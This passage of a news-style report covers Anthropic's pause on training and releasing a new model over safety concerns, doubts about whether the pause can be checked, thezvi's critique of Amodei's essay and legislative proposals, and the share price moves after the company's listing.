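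Such pauses may become more common if capabilities improve faster than filters. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff, and estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

### Reactions to the pause

Some doubted that the announcement meant much. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Fable 5.2 came out on schedule ten days before Anthropic's shares began trading, and that nobody outside the company can check the dates of the training delay. The company's share-sale prospectus had already mentioned that delay in October. The writer still believes that Anthropic did delay something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

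The release pause is slightly easier to check. Outsiders can see whether a stronger model goes on sale, though they can't know when Anthropic would otherwise have launched it. If the evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture who now work inside the company have the "employee-like access" that Anthropic promised, they could find out. In his response to the essay, thezvi doubts that the AI companies have fully kept that promise.

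thezvi supports several of Amodei's proposals for legislation, including independent audits of risk assessments, but finds his argument for continuing to build frontier models incomplete. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. According to thezvi, Amodei does not explain why he believes safe development is possible or how the company would notice if he were wrong.

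Amodei also wants the law to require this kind of wait from every frontier developer, with regulators blocking the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that the essay doesn't specify the thresholds, which a qualified agency would set. It also reports that he presents Anthropic's own measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, so until such a law exists, the company can end its pause whenever it judges the filters ready.

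Anthropic's shares opened about 7% higher on 30 November and closed up 15.9%. Tech Trenches points out that the index company MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced index funds to buy them, so nobody can tell how much of the rise was due to the essay. Some of it may reflect investors who welcomed the caution, or at least did not expect it to cost the company much.
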